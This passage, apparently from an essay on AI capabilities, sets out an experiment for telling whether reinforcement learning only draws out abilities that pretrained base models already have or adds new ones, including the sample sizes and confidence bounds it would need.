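2. **Scale.** In each series, train models with 1, 10 and 100 times the compute, with the largest at least the size of GPT-4.5.
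3. **Versions.** Test each base model as it is, after tuning on 1,000 examples in the manner of LIMA, and after extensive reinforcement learning. Make a fourth version by spending the reinforcement learning compute on more pretraining.
4. **Answers.** Search equally hard for the best prompt and sampling method for every version, using separate practice problems, and allow each the same number of tokens in total.
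5. **Problems.** Use new ones that a program can check and nobody can guess, ranging from a few minutes of human work to several weeks.

The researchers would also have to fix the number of attempts in advance. If the base model failed all 10,000 attempts, they could be 95 percent confident that its success rate was below about 0.03 percent. If the version with reinforcement learning then solved the same problem half the time, training would have raised the rate at least 1,600-fold, which "drawing out" would not describe well.

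If reinforcement learning mainly draws out ability the base models already have, they should eventually solve nearly everything their trained versions solve, and need fewer attempts as pretraining grows. If it adds something that pretraining lacks, the trained versions should routinely solve some problems that the base models never solve, and that set should not shrink as pretraining grows. Neither result would be enough to support the sufficiency claim, which requires the base models' success rate on a single attempt to keep rising with scale, on the longest tasks as well as the short ones, until it approaches that of human experts.

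The largest possible training run on human text would be very expensive, and there might not be enough good text for it. OpenAI could run a much cheaper test, since it has the base models behind GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It could give each model thousands of attempts at the same new problems and publish the results. The models' training data would still include model-written text, but the test would show whether a lower loss had enabled them to solve harder problems before reinforcement learning began.
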